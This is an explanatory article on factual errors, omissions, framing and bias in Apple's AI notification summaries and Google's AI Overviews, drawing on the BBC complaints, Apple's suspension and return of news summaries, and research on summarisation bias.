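# Errors and framing in AI news notifications and search summaries

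## What are AI notification summaries and search overviews?

AI notification summaries and search overviews are short texts that a language model writes from other people's writing. A phone, computer or search engine displays them ahead of the original. Apple's notification summaries condense an app's alerts on a phone, tablet or computer into one line. Google's AI Overviews are answers that its Gemini model writes on search results pages, with links to some of the pages it draws on. Google also puts AI-written headlines over news topics in its Discover feed. People can read all of these without opening the source.

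Newspapers have always compressed stories into headlines, but an editor who has the article writes the headline, and the newspaper is responsible for it. A brief AI summary compresses the story further, and readers normally see it before any editor does.

### How a phone produces a notification summary

A news app sends alerts about stories to a reader's phone. Each alert is usually about as long as a headline and appears on the locked screen beside the app's icon. When several alerts from one app go unread, an iPhone stacks them, and Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, replaces them with a one-sentence summary. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) dates the feature to iOS 18.1, a version of the iPhone's operating system.

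The summary sits on top of the stack, and tapping it reveals the original alerts. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione* reproduces a typical example from December 2024, in which three BBC alerts on unrelated stories from the United States, Syria and South Korea became a single line, with semicolons between the items. The first item was false. The feature also summarizes single alerts if they are long enough, even those that drop down as banners while the phone is in use, according to iDownloadBlog's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence Notification Summary on iOS and Mac*.

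A fairly small model condenses the notifications. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, citing Apple's technical report, gives the on-device model roughly three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. In *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) also tied the summaries to that model, but only as his understanding. In June 2026 Apple announced two new on-device models, one with three billion parameters and one with 20 billion that uses only one to four billion at a time. The announcement does not identify the model behind notification summaries, so it is now less certain which one writes them. Apple reserves its most demanding work, such as complex reasoning, for models that run on servers.

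If the model receives only the alerts and not the articles behind them, it has perhaps a dozen words per story and must guess at the rest. With the whole article, it could check what an ambiguous headline meant.

Apple's model very probably summarises notifications from the alert text alone, without access to the articles, so its news summaries would be summaries of headlines. Apple's documentation never says this outright, but three details suggest it. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* describes the summarising of "long or stacked notifications" and does not mention articles. Apple's Mac guide calls the relevant setting "Summarize Notification Previews From", and a preview is the snippet of text inside an alert. When Apple brought the feature back for news apps in a test version of iOS 26, it warned that "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines", according to 9to5Mac's *iOS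 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*.

### How Google produces an AI Overview

When someone enters a search query, Google's systems first decide whether to answer it with an AI Overview. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the overview should add something to the ordinary results, and the systems should have high confidence in its quality. Google tries to avoid showing overviews for highly sensitive or dangerous topics, and for odd or rare queries on which the web has little good material (it calls these "data voids"). It also says overviews "may not appear" for current events and breaking stories, a loose commitment that still allows many overviews about the news.

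Google does not publish the thresholds that determine when an overview appears, so Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries from a server in the United States in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of the queries, and far more often for those phrased as questions.

The next step is retrieval. Google's systems may run several related searches instead of one, a technique that Google's guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, calls "query fan-out". For example, a question about whether to repair or replace an old boiler might set off separate searches on repair costs, boiler lifespans and government grants. Google can link to any page it has indexed, provided it is allowed to show an extract from that page in ordinary results.

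Xu and colleagues report that 29.8% of the web domains cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. They take this as a sign that Google chooses sources for overviews by a separate mechanism from its ordinary ranking. Fan-out may also explain the finding, since overviews could cite pages that turned up only in the side searches. Either way, readers who scan the ordinary results below an overview are often not looking at the pages it came from.

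A customised version of Gemini then writes the text, working alongside Google's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a large database of facts. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Revenue Hits 19% Growth* (2026) reports that overviews have moved to Gemini 3. The general method is called retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model composes its answer from text retrieved for the query, whereas a plain chatbot relies on what it learned in training. Google argues that overviews therefore invent things less often than other language-model products do. This is plausible, since a model supplied with the right page relies less on guesswork, but it can still misread a page or combine two pages that do not belong together. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that "AI Overviews can and will make mistakes."

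Google places AI overviews above all other results and folds longer ones behind a "Show more" button, so readers first see only the opening of those. Search Engine Land found that underlined words in the text opened a new Google search, while smaller link icons opened a side panel that led to publishers and other outside sites. A reader who clicks an underlined phrase to check it may therefore land on another results page.

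Users cannot turn AI Overviews off, but after a search they can pick a "Web" filter that leaves only text links. Google lets site owners limit the extracts it shows from a page, but these limits apply throughout Search, so an owner who blocks extracts to stay out of overviews also loses the description under the page's ordinary result.

Long before Gemini, Google answered questions at the top of the results page with featured snippets, which quote a passage from one web page and link to it. The page could be wrong, or the passage could mislead out of context, but a reader could find the quoted words on the original page. An AI Overview consists of new sentences. It may combine a figure from one site with a condition from another, and the combined statement may not appear on any web page.

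Google has started to combine AI Overviews with its other forms of search. In July 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), told investors in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company had brought AI Overviews together with AI Mode, its more conversational form of search. After the next quarter's results, The Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* reported that Google was merging both with traditional search. Most research on AI Overviews dates from when they were a distinct box on the page.

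### Unrequested, first in line, and under whose name

Someone who asks a chatbot for the gist of an article expects a summary, but Apple's and Google's summaries appear without being requested. iPhone owners can choose which apps to include, after which the summaries are automatic, and Google users don't get even that choice. Both products put the summary above the stack of notifications or the search results, with the original one tap or click further away. The summary also looks complete, so a reader can stop there without feeling that they have left something unfinished.

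Notification summaries and search overviews differ in who appears to have written them. A notification summary of BBC alerts appears with the BBC's icon, so the natural assumption is that the BBC wrote it. The BBC complained to Apple about this, and a spokesperson told reporters that its audiences must be able to trust "any information or journalism published in our name and that includes notifications." An AI Overview appears on Google's page under Google's label, so a reader who thinks about its origin will probably credit or blame Google, though Xu and colleagues suspect that many users do not realise a machine wrote the answer. An error in a notification summary therefore first harms a publisher that had no part in writing it, while an error in an overview first harms Google, although the links lend the overview some of the authority of the sites it cites.

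### Four ways to get a headline wrong

Critics tend to call every fault in an AI summary a hallucination. That lumps together several faults which call for different checks, and an invented example helps to separate them. Suppose that a newspaper in the made-up town of Norwood sends this alert: "Council votes 5–4 to close library until June for repairs". Suppose too that the alert and the article behind it are accurate, and that neither mentions the roof. Here are four invented summaries of it:

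- "Council votes to close library for good"
- "Leaking roof forces council to close library until June"
- "Council votes to close library"
- "Norwood loses its library until June as split council backs repairs"

"For good" is a factual error, meaning a false statement. The leaking roof is an unsupported claim, meaning a statement that the cited pages (or, for a notification summary, the alerts) contradict or do not contain, whether or not it is true. Norwood's library roof may well leak, but the newspaper did not report that it does.

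"Council votes to close library" is true, and the source supports it, but it misleads because most people would take it to mean a permanent closure. This is an example of omission, which means leaving out something that readers need in order to understand the rest. The last version keeps the date, the repairs and the division on the council, and adds nothing false, but it stresses loss and quarrelling where the original stressed a building job. This is an example of framing, which can change a reader's view even when every statement is true. Framing is the choice of what to stress and what to leave out, so omission is one way to frame a story. Every summary leaves things out, so whether an omission misleads is always partly a matter of judgement.

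Factual errors and unsupported claims overlap but are not the same. "For good" is both, since the alert gives June as the end of the closure. But if the real vote was 6–3 and the newspaper had miscounted, a summary that repeated "5–4" would be wrong but fully supported by its source. An auditor can find unsupported claims by comparing the summary with the source, but to find factual errors, the auditor has to learn what the council actually did. Framing is harder still to measure, because its effect shows only in what readers believe afterward.

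Xu and colleagues divide unsupported claims into those that the cited page contradicts and those that it does not address. They label the second group "omission", apparently meaning that the page lacks the claim. The word ordinarily means that the summary leaves out something the page contains, which is close to the opposite fault.

### How many people see them

Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, the published text of his speech to Google's developer conference in May, said AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly active users. In March 2025 the company had claimed more than a billion. Google's help page lists well over 200 countries and territories where overviews are available. Pichai did not explain what makes someone an active user of a feature that appears without users asking for it, and the number may include anyone who was shown a single overview in a month. It measures exposure and is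 weak evidence of how many people read the text or relied on it.

Apple's guides list the devices that support notification summaries but don't give the number of users. On iOS 27, the feature needs an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or a model from the iPhone 16 onwards, while the operating system runs on phones as old as the iPhone 11. On tablets, it needs an iPad with an M1 chip or later, or the iPad mini with the A17 Pro chip. The Decoder refers to "hundreds of millions" of iPhones, iPads and Macs, but this is the outlet's own figure and also covers summaries of text messages and emails. The audience for AI summaries of news alerts must be smaller, because it includes only people who have a news app, allow it to send alerts and have left summaries on for it.

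## What did Apple's summaries get wrong, and what did Apple do?

Apple began releasing its AI features in the United Kingdom on 11 December 2024, according to Silicon UK's *Journalism Group Calls On Apple To Remove AI Feature*. Notification summaries had been available to iPhone owners elsewhere since October. Within two days of the UK launch, a false summary appeared under the BBC's name, and the BBC complained. Apple withdrew the summaries for news apps in January 2025 and restored them in September with new warnings.

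### The Mangione alert

On 13 December (the date TechSpot gives), Apple's software condensed three BBC News alerts into one line. The first item was "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione had not shot himself. He was in a Pennsylvania prison after police arrested him over the killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare.

The other two items were accurate, as the BBC acknowledged in its report on its complaint. "Syrian mother hopes Assad pays the price" followed the overthrow of Bashar al-Assad's government, and "South Korea police raid Yoon Suk Yeol's office" concerned the country's president. Their accuracy may well have made things worse, since a reader who already knew the Syrian and Korean news had two good reasons to trust the item about Mangione.

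The BBC later printed an accurate notification next to the false summary in its article *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*. The notification began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court" and also mentioned his fight against extradition to New York. The shooting it refers to is the killing of Thompson, and it doesn't mention anyone harming himself. If this was the alert Apple's model summarized, "shoots himself" was both a factual error and a claim unsupported by the source.

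In at least one earlier case, in November, a summary of New York Times alerts included the words "Netanyahu arrested". The BBC could not verify the screenshot of that summary, and the New York Times declined to comment. The Mangione alert caused more trouble because the publisher, the BBC, objected. Its spokesperson said the BBC had contacted Apple "to raise this concern and fix the problem". Apple declined to comment publicly.

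Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press-freedom organisation, went further and asked Apple to remove the feature. CNN's *Apple urged to remove new AI feature after falsely summarizing news reports* (2024) dates the request to 18 December. Vincent Berthier, who heads RSF's technology and journalism desk, argued that AI systems run on probability and that "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice."

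A language model does choose its words by probability, but we cannot infer from this how often the result is false. Berthier's argument about dice would apply equally to a system that got one headline in ten million wrong, and few editors would worry about that system. His other argument, that false statements damage the outlet whose name they carry, is better. RSF also wanted the law changed, because the European Union's AI Act had not classed systems that generate information as high-risk.

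### A darts final and a tennis player

BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* describes the next two errors the BBC reported, both from Friday 3 January 2025. Littler had won his PDC World Championship semi-final the night before and was due to play the final on Friday evening. Earlier that day, some users of the BBC News app saw a summary that began "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship". The rest of the summary, on rising flu cases and South Korean investigators calling off an attempted arrest, was accurate.

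Within hours, some users of the BBC Sport app saw a summary that read "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish and had not come out as gay. The original alert appears to have been about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian tennis player, and the effect of his openness on the sport.

The BBC Sport summary also included a correct item on the darts: Littler "faces Michael van Gerwen" in the final. Apple's software therefore showed some users of one BBC app that the final was still to come, on the same day that it gave some users of another BBC app a result for it.

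The BBC thought most people's summaries were probably unique, because each device combines the alerts it has received. This makes errors hard to trace. BBC editors knew which alerts they had sent, but they had no obvious way to see the summary on each phone unless someone took a screenshot. A newspaper that prints a false headline can at least find it, correct it and tell its readers.

### Apple's first reply

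Apple responded on Monday 6 January, more than three weeks after the first complaint. It said the features were in beta, meaning still in testing, and that receiving the summaries was optional. Users could report an "unexpected notification summary", a mild term for a false report that a man had shot himself. Apple also promised an update in the coming weeks to "further clarify when the text being displayed is summarization provided by Apple Intelligence."

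Apple had promised to make the summaries' authorship clearer. On accuracy, it promised only to keep improving them with the help of users' feedback. A clear label would make readers less likely to blame the BBC for Apple's mistakes, which was part of the BBC's complaint. But readers still could not tell from the label whether a summary was correct, for example about whether Littler had won the darts.

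Berthier made much the same objection the next day. He said labelling "just transfers the responsibility to users", who would have to check whether each item was true. Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the Guardian, told BBC radio that the product was "clearly not ready" and that Apple should withdraw it. The National Union of Journalists also called for its removal. In a narrower statement, the BBC said that the summaries did not reflect its journalism and in some cases completely contradicted it, and asked Apple to deal with the problem urgently.

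By then, Apple's summaries of other publishers' alerts had also contained errors. A faulty summary of a New York Times story about the anniversary of the Capitol riot appears to date from the day Apple replied. Vibe 107.6's *Apple suspends AI-generated news summaries after criticism over misleading notifications* also names Sky News and the Daily Telegraph as affected outlets, and mentions a summary suggesting that Sir Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, had changed his mind about inheritance tax. The last error before Apple changed course involved the Washington Post, whose technology columnist, Geoffrey Fowler, publicised it, according to BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

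### The pause

On Thursday 16 January Apple released a test version of iOS 18.3 that disabled summaries for every app in the News & Entertainment category. SAN's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* gives the date. Apple made the same change on iPads and Macs. It told reporters the summaries would be "temporarily unavailable" while it worked on improvements, but did not say when they would return.

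Other apps kept their summaries, but Apple changed how these looked and how users could control them. 9to5Mac's *iOS Decoded* goes through the details:

- Summaries on the lock screen now appeared in italics. Previously only a small icon had distinguished them from ordinary notifications.
- People who turned the feature on saw a notice that it was in beta and that summaries "may contain errors".
- Users could switch off summaries for a single app from the lock screen, by swiping left on a notification and choosing "Options" and then "Turn Off Summaries". Before, they had to find the switch in Settings.

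According to MacTrast, the notice also warned that summarising might change the meaning of headlines and advised users to "Double check important information." This warning was strange in a version that no longer summarised news. Perhaps Apple meant it for users who were agreeing in advance to news summaries, for when the feature returned.

At first these changes reached only people who were testing the software. Apple released iOS 18.3 to the public on 27 January, the date of MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 With Visual Intelligence and Notification Summary Improvements* (2025). Ordinary iPhones presumably kept summarising the news for eleven days after Apple announced the suspension, or longer if their owners put off the update. On updated phones, the list of apps in Settings showed "Temporarily Unavailable" beneath those Apple had excluded, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 18.3 will temporarily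 remove a feature from your iPhone*.

The same release turned on Apple Intelligence automatically on devices that could run it. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Features* notes that owners previously had to switch it on themselves. Apple withdrew its news summaries in the same update that probably brought its other summaries to many more people.

The complaints were about news, so it is not obvious why Apple also turned off summaries for entertainment apps. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* suggests the reason may be that apps such as Podcasts and YouTube often send alerts worded like news headlines. If that plausible explanation is right, Apple saw headlines as the problem, whichever app they came from.

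The BBC welcomed the pause and said it looked forward to working with Apple. RSF wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No company can meet that condition with a language model alone. Jonathan Bright, head of AI for public services at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that firms have no systematic way to guarantee that a model will never make things up, "apart from human oversight". People can hardly check summaries that a phone generates for its owner alone. RSF's condition therefore amounted to a permanent ban, which is a defensible position but gave Apple no standard it could meet. A maximum error rate, with Apple's results made public, would have provided one.

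### The return, with warnings

Apple restored news summaries in the fourth test version of iOS 26 on 22 July 2025. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps*, Apple said it had improved the summaries and dealt with the problems that could cause confusion over headlines. Apple also planned to keep testing them until the public release.

After installing the test version, users saw a set-up screen that let them choose summaries separately for news and entertainment apps, communication and social apps, and all other apps. Those who chose news and entertainment saw a bright red warning. It still said that summaries could change the meaning of the original, but according to 9to5Mac, the advice to double-check important information had become "Verify information." Users who followed that literally would have to check everything, which would make the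 summaries useless to them.

Apple also labelled the summaries. 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* shows summaries from news apps in italics, with a line of small text reading "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". Summaries from other kinds of app had only the italics. Users who updated also saw a one-time question beneath a summarised stack of news alerts, asking whether they wanted to continue with summaries for that app, with the buttons "Turn Off" and "Continue".

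The permanent line of text addresses the BBC's complaint more directly than the red warning does. Users see the red warning when they turn the feature on, perhaps months before they see a false summary. The line appears with every news summary, though readers may not notice it.

Early examples from the test version were odd. *AI summaries reactivated*, from the German technology outlet heise, discusses a summary of five alerts from Apple's own News app that read "Cannabis smells everywhere; Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal; smell and age intelligence". Heise found that every item was true but that together they made little sense, which it blamed on the shortage of material in the alerts. It did not expect Apple to let the model look inside apps or follow links soon, partly because this would fit poorly with the company's emphasis on privacy.

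If heise is right about the cause, a better model could avoid misreading an alert but could not recover a fact the alert left out. Heise also reported that the BBC had asked Apple not to bring the summaries back at all, a firmer position than the BBC took publicly in January.

Apple released iOS 26 to the public on 15 September 2025 (MacRumors, *Apple Releases iOS 26 and iPadOS 26 With New Liquid Glass Design*). The release notes, *About iOS 26 Updates*, list changes as small as adjustable snooze times for alarms, but they don't mention the return of news summaries, whose removal Apple had announced in the notes for iOS 18.3.

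### Did users have to choose news summaries?

Reports disagree about whether the restored summaries were on by default. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* said that iOS 26 would turn them on automatically for anyone who turned on Apple Intelligence, but later said only that this "seems" to be the case. 9to5Mac and MacRumors described a choice at set-up. When the public version came out, AppleInsider likewise wrote that news summaries were back only for people willing to trust them.

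Apple describes notification summaries as something users choose to turn on. In its notes for iOS 18.3, which MacTrast reprinted, Apple promised that "users who opt-in" would see news summaries again once they became available. Apple's current iPhone guide has users turn on "Summarize Notifications", choose which notifications to summarise, and then confirm the selection. Apple gave the same steps in its iPad guide for the previous generation of software.

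None of these pages covers people who had agreed to news summaries before or during the pause and then installed iOS 26. The "Continue" button suggests that on some phones the summaries were already running when the question appeared. iDownloadBlog also quotes Apple as saying that the summaries would "automatically appear when available", which fits people who had already opted in. The most likely explanation is that news summaries were opt-in, but that some owners who had agreed earlier got them back without choosing again. Apple Intelligence as a whole has turned on automatically since iOS 18.3, which probably added to the confusion.

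### iOS 27 and the newer models

Apple set the release of iOS 27 for 14 September 2026. Neither the release notes, reproduced in full in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27*, nor Apple's June announcement, *WWDC26* (2026), mentions news summaries or their accuracy. The general summary feature remains, and Apple's guide for iOS 27 still explains how to turn it on. Apple has also extended the idea to household devices, and iOS 27 can merge related alerts from several of them into a single notification.

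The notes mention newer on-device models only in connection with more expressive Siri voices and more accurate dictation. Both features require an iPhone Air, an iPhone 17 Pro or later. Notification summaries also run on the iPhone 15 Pro, which supports neither feature, so on that phone at least, the summaries presumably come from a different model. Summaries may be better on newer phones, or they may be the same on all of them.

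### How often were the summaries wrong?

Apple's release notes, guides and announcements give no error rate for news summaries before or after the pause, and neither do the BBC or the technology outlets that followed the story. When the BBC wrote about the affair in January 2025, Apple had not disclosed how many error reports it had received from users. That number would have been of limited use because people report only the errors they notice.

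The well-known examples show that the errors happened, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people rarely share screenshots of accurate summaries. Three of the eight items in the three BBC screenshots were false, but that 38% is meaningless as an error rate.

We can't tell from the examples how often the summaries were wrong. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a million people each receive ten summaries of news alerts a day. If one summary in 100,000 contained a false statement, there would be 100 false summaries a day, enough for reporters to keep finding examples. If one in 100 did, there would be 100,000 a day. The public might see the same handful of screenshots in both cases, even though the feature would be very reliable in the first and harmful in the second.

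The closest thing to a count of errors comes from one journalist, Ryan Christoffel of 9to5Mac. About a month after the public release of iOS 26, he wrote that he had seen about one inaccurate summary a week under iOS 18, across all his apps, but could not recall any since news summaries returned. He had also looked for reports of new controversies and found none, even though many more people now owned a phone that could produce the summaries.

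This is mildly encouraging, but it is one man's recollection, it covers text messages and everything else as well as news, and he does not say how many summaries he received. He would also have missed errors in any stack of notifications he never opened, and the feature is meant to save people from having to open them.

The lack of a new scandal also has several possible explanations. The summaries may have got better, and 9to5Mac thinks Apple did improve the models. But few people may have opted in, or publishers may object less now that Apple's name is on the mistakes. The known cases are also weak evidence of how the summaries perform in other languages. The errors that made the news in 2024 and 2025 involved British and American publishers, while Apple Intelligence now supports 15 languages, including Turkish, Vietnamese and Japanese.

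Apple could measure how often its news summaries are false without looking at anybody's phone. News alerts are public, so the company could run its model on several thousand of them, grouped in stacks like those on a real lock screen, and publish the result.

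## Why does shortening a news item change its meaning?

An editor has already cut a news alert to about a dozen words, and several of them, such as "may", "former", "accused of" or "until June", limit what the alert claims. These words are the easiest to remove because the sentence is usually still grammatical without them. If a phone cut off a long alert, readers would see that something was missing, but they can't see what has been left out of a rewritten one.

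Apple (2024) acknowledged this risk in an overview of its models the summer before it launched notification summaries, writing that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance or other details in ways that are undesirable." Apple had its larger server models write example summaries, kept the best ones and trained the phone's model on those. Human graders then judged 750 summaries for each type of use, including summaries of stacked items, and rated a summary as good only if it did well on all five criteria. Apple did not report how often summaries lost something important.

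### Five kinds of failure

Suppose the newspaper in the made-up town of Norwood sends this alert: "Norwood mayor may ask police to investigate former treasurer over missing grant". The table shows five ways a shorter version could go wrong.

| Failure | Invented summary | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A qualifier disappears | "Norwood mayor may ask police to investigate treasurer" | Suspicion falls on the present treasurer |
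| A possible event becomes a completed one | "Police investigate former Norwood treasurer" | Readers think an investigation has begun |
| The actor changes | "Former Norwood treasurer may ask police to investigate missing grant" | The suspect becomes the accuser |
| Two alerts merge | "Norwood head teacher faces police investigation over missing grant" | A head teacher from an unrelated alert becomes the suspect |
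| A guess fills a gap | "Norwood mayor may ask police to investigate stolen grant" | A grant that somebody may have mislaid becomes a theft |

All five read naturally and take most of their words from the newspaper, so a check that only counted shared words would probably pass them.

Real errors can fit more than one row. Apple's "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal" combined one player's nationality with another's name. The model may have merged two alerts about tennis, or the alert may not have named the Brazilian and the model guessed a famous player. The Luke Littler summary is easier to place because it said he had won a match he had yet to play. In a headline, only a small word or an ending may distinguish a planned event from an actual one, as in "Littler to play final" and "Littler plays final."

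Researchers who test summarising software use a similar list of errors. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) gives a standard version: the wrong event, the wrong person or thing, the wrong time or place, a false link between two statements, a pronoun that refers to the wrong person, or information missing from the source. The list has no category for summaries that are accurate but misleading.

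### "Netanyahu arrested", word by word

On 21 November 2024, Apple's software condensed three New York Times alerts into one line: "Netanyahu arrested; Jussie Smollett's conviction overturned; Matt Gaetz withdraws from consideration". Ken Schwencke, a journalist at the investigative outlet ProPublica, posted a screenshot, which BBC News reproduced but could not verify. The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the arrest of Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, but he had not been arrested.

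Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines* paraphrases the original headline without quoting it. A likely wording is "International Criminal Court issues arrest warrant for Netanyahu", which will do as a stand-in. Going from this to "Netanyahu arrested" takes several changes:

- "International Criminal Court" disappears. The summary has no actor, and most readers would assume that police had made the arrest.
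- "Issues" disappears. This was the headline's verb, and it described the only thing that had happened.
- "Arrest" becomes "arrested". In the headline it only tells readers what kind of warrant the court issued, while in the summary it is the event.
- "Warrant" disappears. A warrant authorises an arrest that has not yet happened, and a court normally issues one because the person is still free. The summary therefore came close to reversing Netanyahu's situation.
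- "For" disappears. It had marked Netanyahu as the target of a document, and without it he becomes a man in custody.

An arrest might follow a warrant within days for an ordinary suspect, but Netanyahu's arrest was a much more remote prospect. The International Criminal Court has no police force and relies on its member states to make arrests, as GZERO Media explained. Neither Israel nor the United States is a member. Netanyahu risked arrest only if he travelled to one of the 124 member countries, and even then its authorities would have had to act on the warrant.

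Lack of space doesn't explain the error. "Netanyahu arrest warrant issued" has 31 characters, and the other two items on the same line have 39 each. The model could have mentioned the warrant, and the Netanyahu item would still have been the shortest of the three.

A more plausible explanation is that the model fell back on a familiar pattern. Language models tend to produce words that often go together, and a name followed by "arrested" is a very common headline. Stories about a warrant from a court that has no police are much rarer. This is a guess about one error, but the Mangione alert fits it. There too, a background noun, the "shooting" in "CEO shooting suspect", apparently became the main verb in "shoots himself".

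### The "vaccine lawyer"

The technology blog Pixel Envy, commenting on the BBC's complaint, gave a subtler example from its author's own notifications. Apple's summary described a story as "vaccine lawyer helps pick health officials", but the lawyer was anti-vaccine and thinks that immunising people against polio is dangerous.

"Vaccine lawyer" is hard to call false because a noun before "lawyer" usually names the lawyer's field rather than the side they take. A divorce lawyer, for example, need not approve of divorce. A lawyer who fights vaccines could be a vaccine lawyer in this sense, so an auditor who compared the summary with the story might accept the phrase.

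Leaving out the five-character prefix "anti-" was framing by omission, because the summary lost the reason the story was news. Without the prefix, the story sounds like a routine appointment process in which a lawyer who knows about vaccines helps to choose health officials. Readers who learn that the lawyer opposes polio immunisation may expect a change in health policy.

Apple's summary gave no indication of the lawyer's views. Someone could defend leaving out "anti-vaccine" as more neutral, since some of the people it describes reject the label, but an editor with that worry could write "lawyer who opposes polio vaccine".

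Errors like this probably go unnoticed more often than "Netanyahu arrested" does, because a claim about a vaccine lawyer gives readers no reason to check it. The arrest of a prime minister is startling, so many people would open the story or look for another report of it.

Researchers have measured the loss of qualifiers more systematically in science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three ways of broadening a result: dropping the quantity, so that a finding about some people sounds like one about everybody; restating a past-tense result as a present-tense fact; and turning a finding into a recommendation. The original medical abstracts contained such a broad conclusion in 20 cases out of 100, compared with 65 for ChatGPT-4o's summaries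 of the same abstracts.

Instructing the models to avoid inaccuracies made matters worse, raising the number to 80. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, so the problem isn't inevitable. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether a summary went further than its source, not whether its broader conclusions were true. They tested the newest of these models in March 2025, and companies have since replaced them.

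Shortening removes some signs of doubt more than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that compressing transcripts of Japanese medical videos removed conversational hedges, while formal hedges did not become rarer. This is mildly reassuring about words such as "alleged", but the finding may not apply to news alerts, which have less spare material to cut first than a rambling transcript.

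### Filling gaps with what is usual

A model can also add assumptions while it shortens. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (February 2026), by the non-profit AI Forensics, tested Apple's on-device model for such assumptions.

Researchers wrote 200 fictional news stories that mentioned the main character's ethnicity, each in four versions that differed only in that detail. The Decoder reports that an AI model summarised every version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries. The model kept the ethnicity in 53% of summaries when the character was White, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian.

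Each of those summaries could have been accurate. An editor might reasonably mention ethnicity only in stories where it matters, but the four versions told the same story, so relevance can't explain the difference. The bias appears only when someone compares many summaries, so no reader could find it by checking an alert against its summary. People who read many summaries probably see "Asian" or "Hispanic" attached to the news more often than "White", even if the newspapers mention all three equally often.

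The model may have learned this pattern from news writing, where reporters seldom describe anyone as White. It showed a related pattern with 200 real BBC headlines, keeping women's first names in 80% of summaries and men's in 69%.

In a larger test, AI Forensics invented more than 70,000 short texts, each mentioning two people with different jobs and then using a "he" or "she" that could refer to either. A faithful summary would keep the ambiguity. The model assigned the pronoun to one of the two people in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices followed a gender stereotype, such as a female nurse or a male surgeon.

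By those percentages, about 52% of all the summaries followed a stereotype, 25% went against one and 23% left the pronoun open. The model followed stereotypes in about two-thirds of its choices, compared with the roughly half expected from random choice, so it is biased. The bigger fault is that it chose at all, because the text supported none of its choices, including those that went against stereotype.

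The researchers also wrote 900 ambiguous texts on other social characteristics, including religion, disability and sexual orientation. The model invented a connection in 15% of them, and 72% of those connections matched a common prejudice. One text didn't specify which of two clients had tested positive for something, and the summary said it was the client who was gay. Google's Gemma3-1B, with about a third as many parameters, invented connections in only 6% of cases. The small size of Apple's model, which has to fit on a phone, therefore can't explain the whole problem.

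These figures don't measure how often the notifications people receive are wrong. AI Forensics tested the model through Apple's interface for app developers and wrote most of the texts itself. It acknowledged, according to AppleInsider, that they were "synthetic constructions designed to probe specific bias dimensions, not naturalistic notifications." Real news alerts seldom contain pronouns, let alone an ambiguous "she". Apple also gives its model extra training for notification summaries, which tests through the developer interface may not include.

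Apple has also replaced the model. When it announced the new one in June 2026, it reported that graders preferred the new model's answers on 45.6% of general text prompts and the old model's on 23.3%. Apple gave no figures for the biases that AI Forensics found, and graders could have preferred an answer for its style as easily as for its accuracy.

### How often do summaries frame the news?

In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) classified 27 models' summaries of BBC News articles, 15,499 in total, as "framed" or "not framed". A summary counted as framed if it interpreted the event for the reader, for example by assigning blame, using loaded words or stressing one side, and as not framed if it conveyed the main event without such interpretation.

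One example concerns a study of meat sold in South Africa. The human-written summary reports that burgers and sausages contained donkey, water buffalo and goat. A model wrote instead that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal over the sale of meat products that contain animals". All meat products contain animals, so the news was which species were found. The model left that out and added a scandal.

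More than 15,000 summaries were too many to read that carefully, so Pastorino and Moosavi had three OpenAI models label each one and used the majority label. A linguistics expert then labelled a random sample of 320 and consulted a second expert about doubtful cases. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the models' "framed" labels, but they considered 16.3% of the summaries labelled "not framed" to be framed.

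Pastorino and Moosavi used these two figures to correct the totals. Every summary that the models labelled framed counts as 0.778 of a framed summary, and every other one as 0.163. If *p* is the share that the models labelled framed, the corrected rate is:

corrected rate = 0.163 + 0.615 × *p*

The corrected rate therefore stays between 16.3% and 77.8%, whatever the summaries are like. The correction also shrinks differences between models, so a gap of ten percentage points becomes about six.

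The corrected framing rate for human-written summaries was about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science. Nearly all of the more capable models, such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama, exceeded the human rate on politics, and many exceeded it on health and science. Older and smaller models often scored below the human writers, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation.

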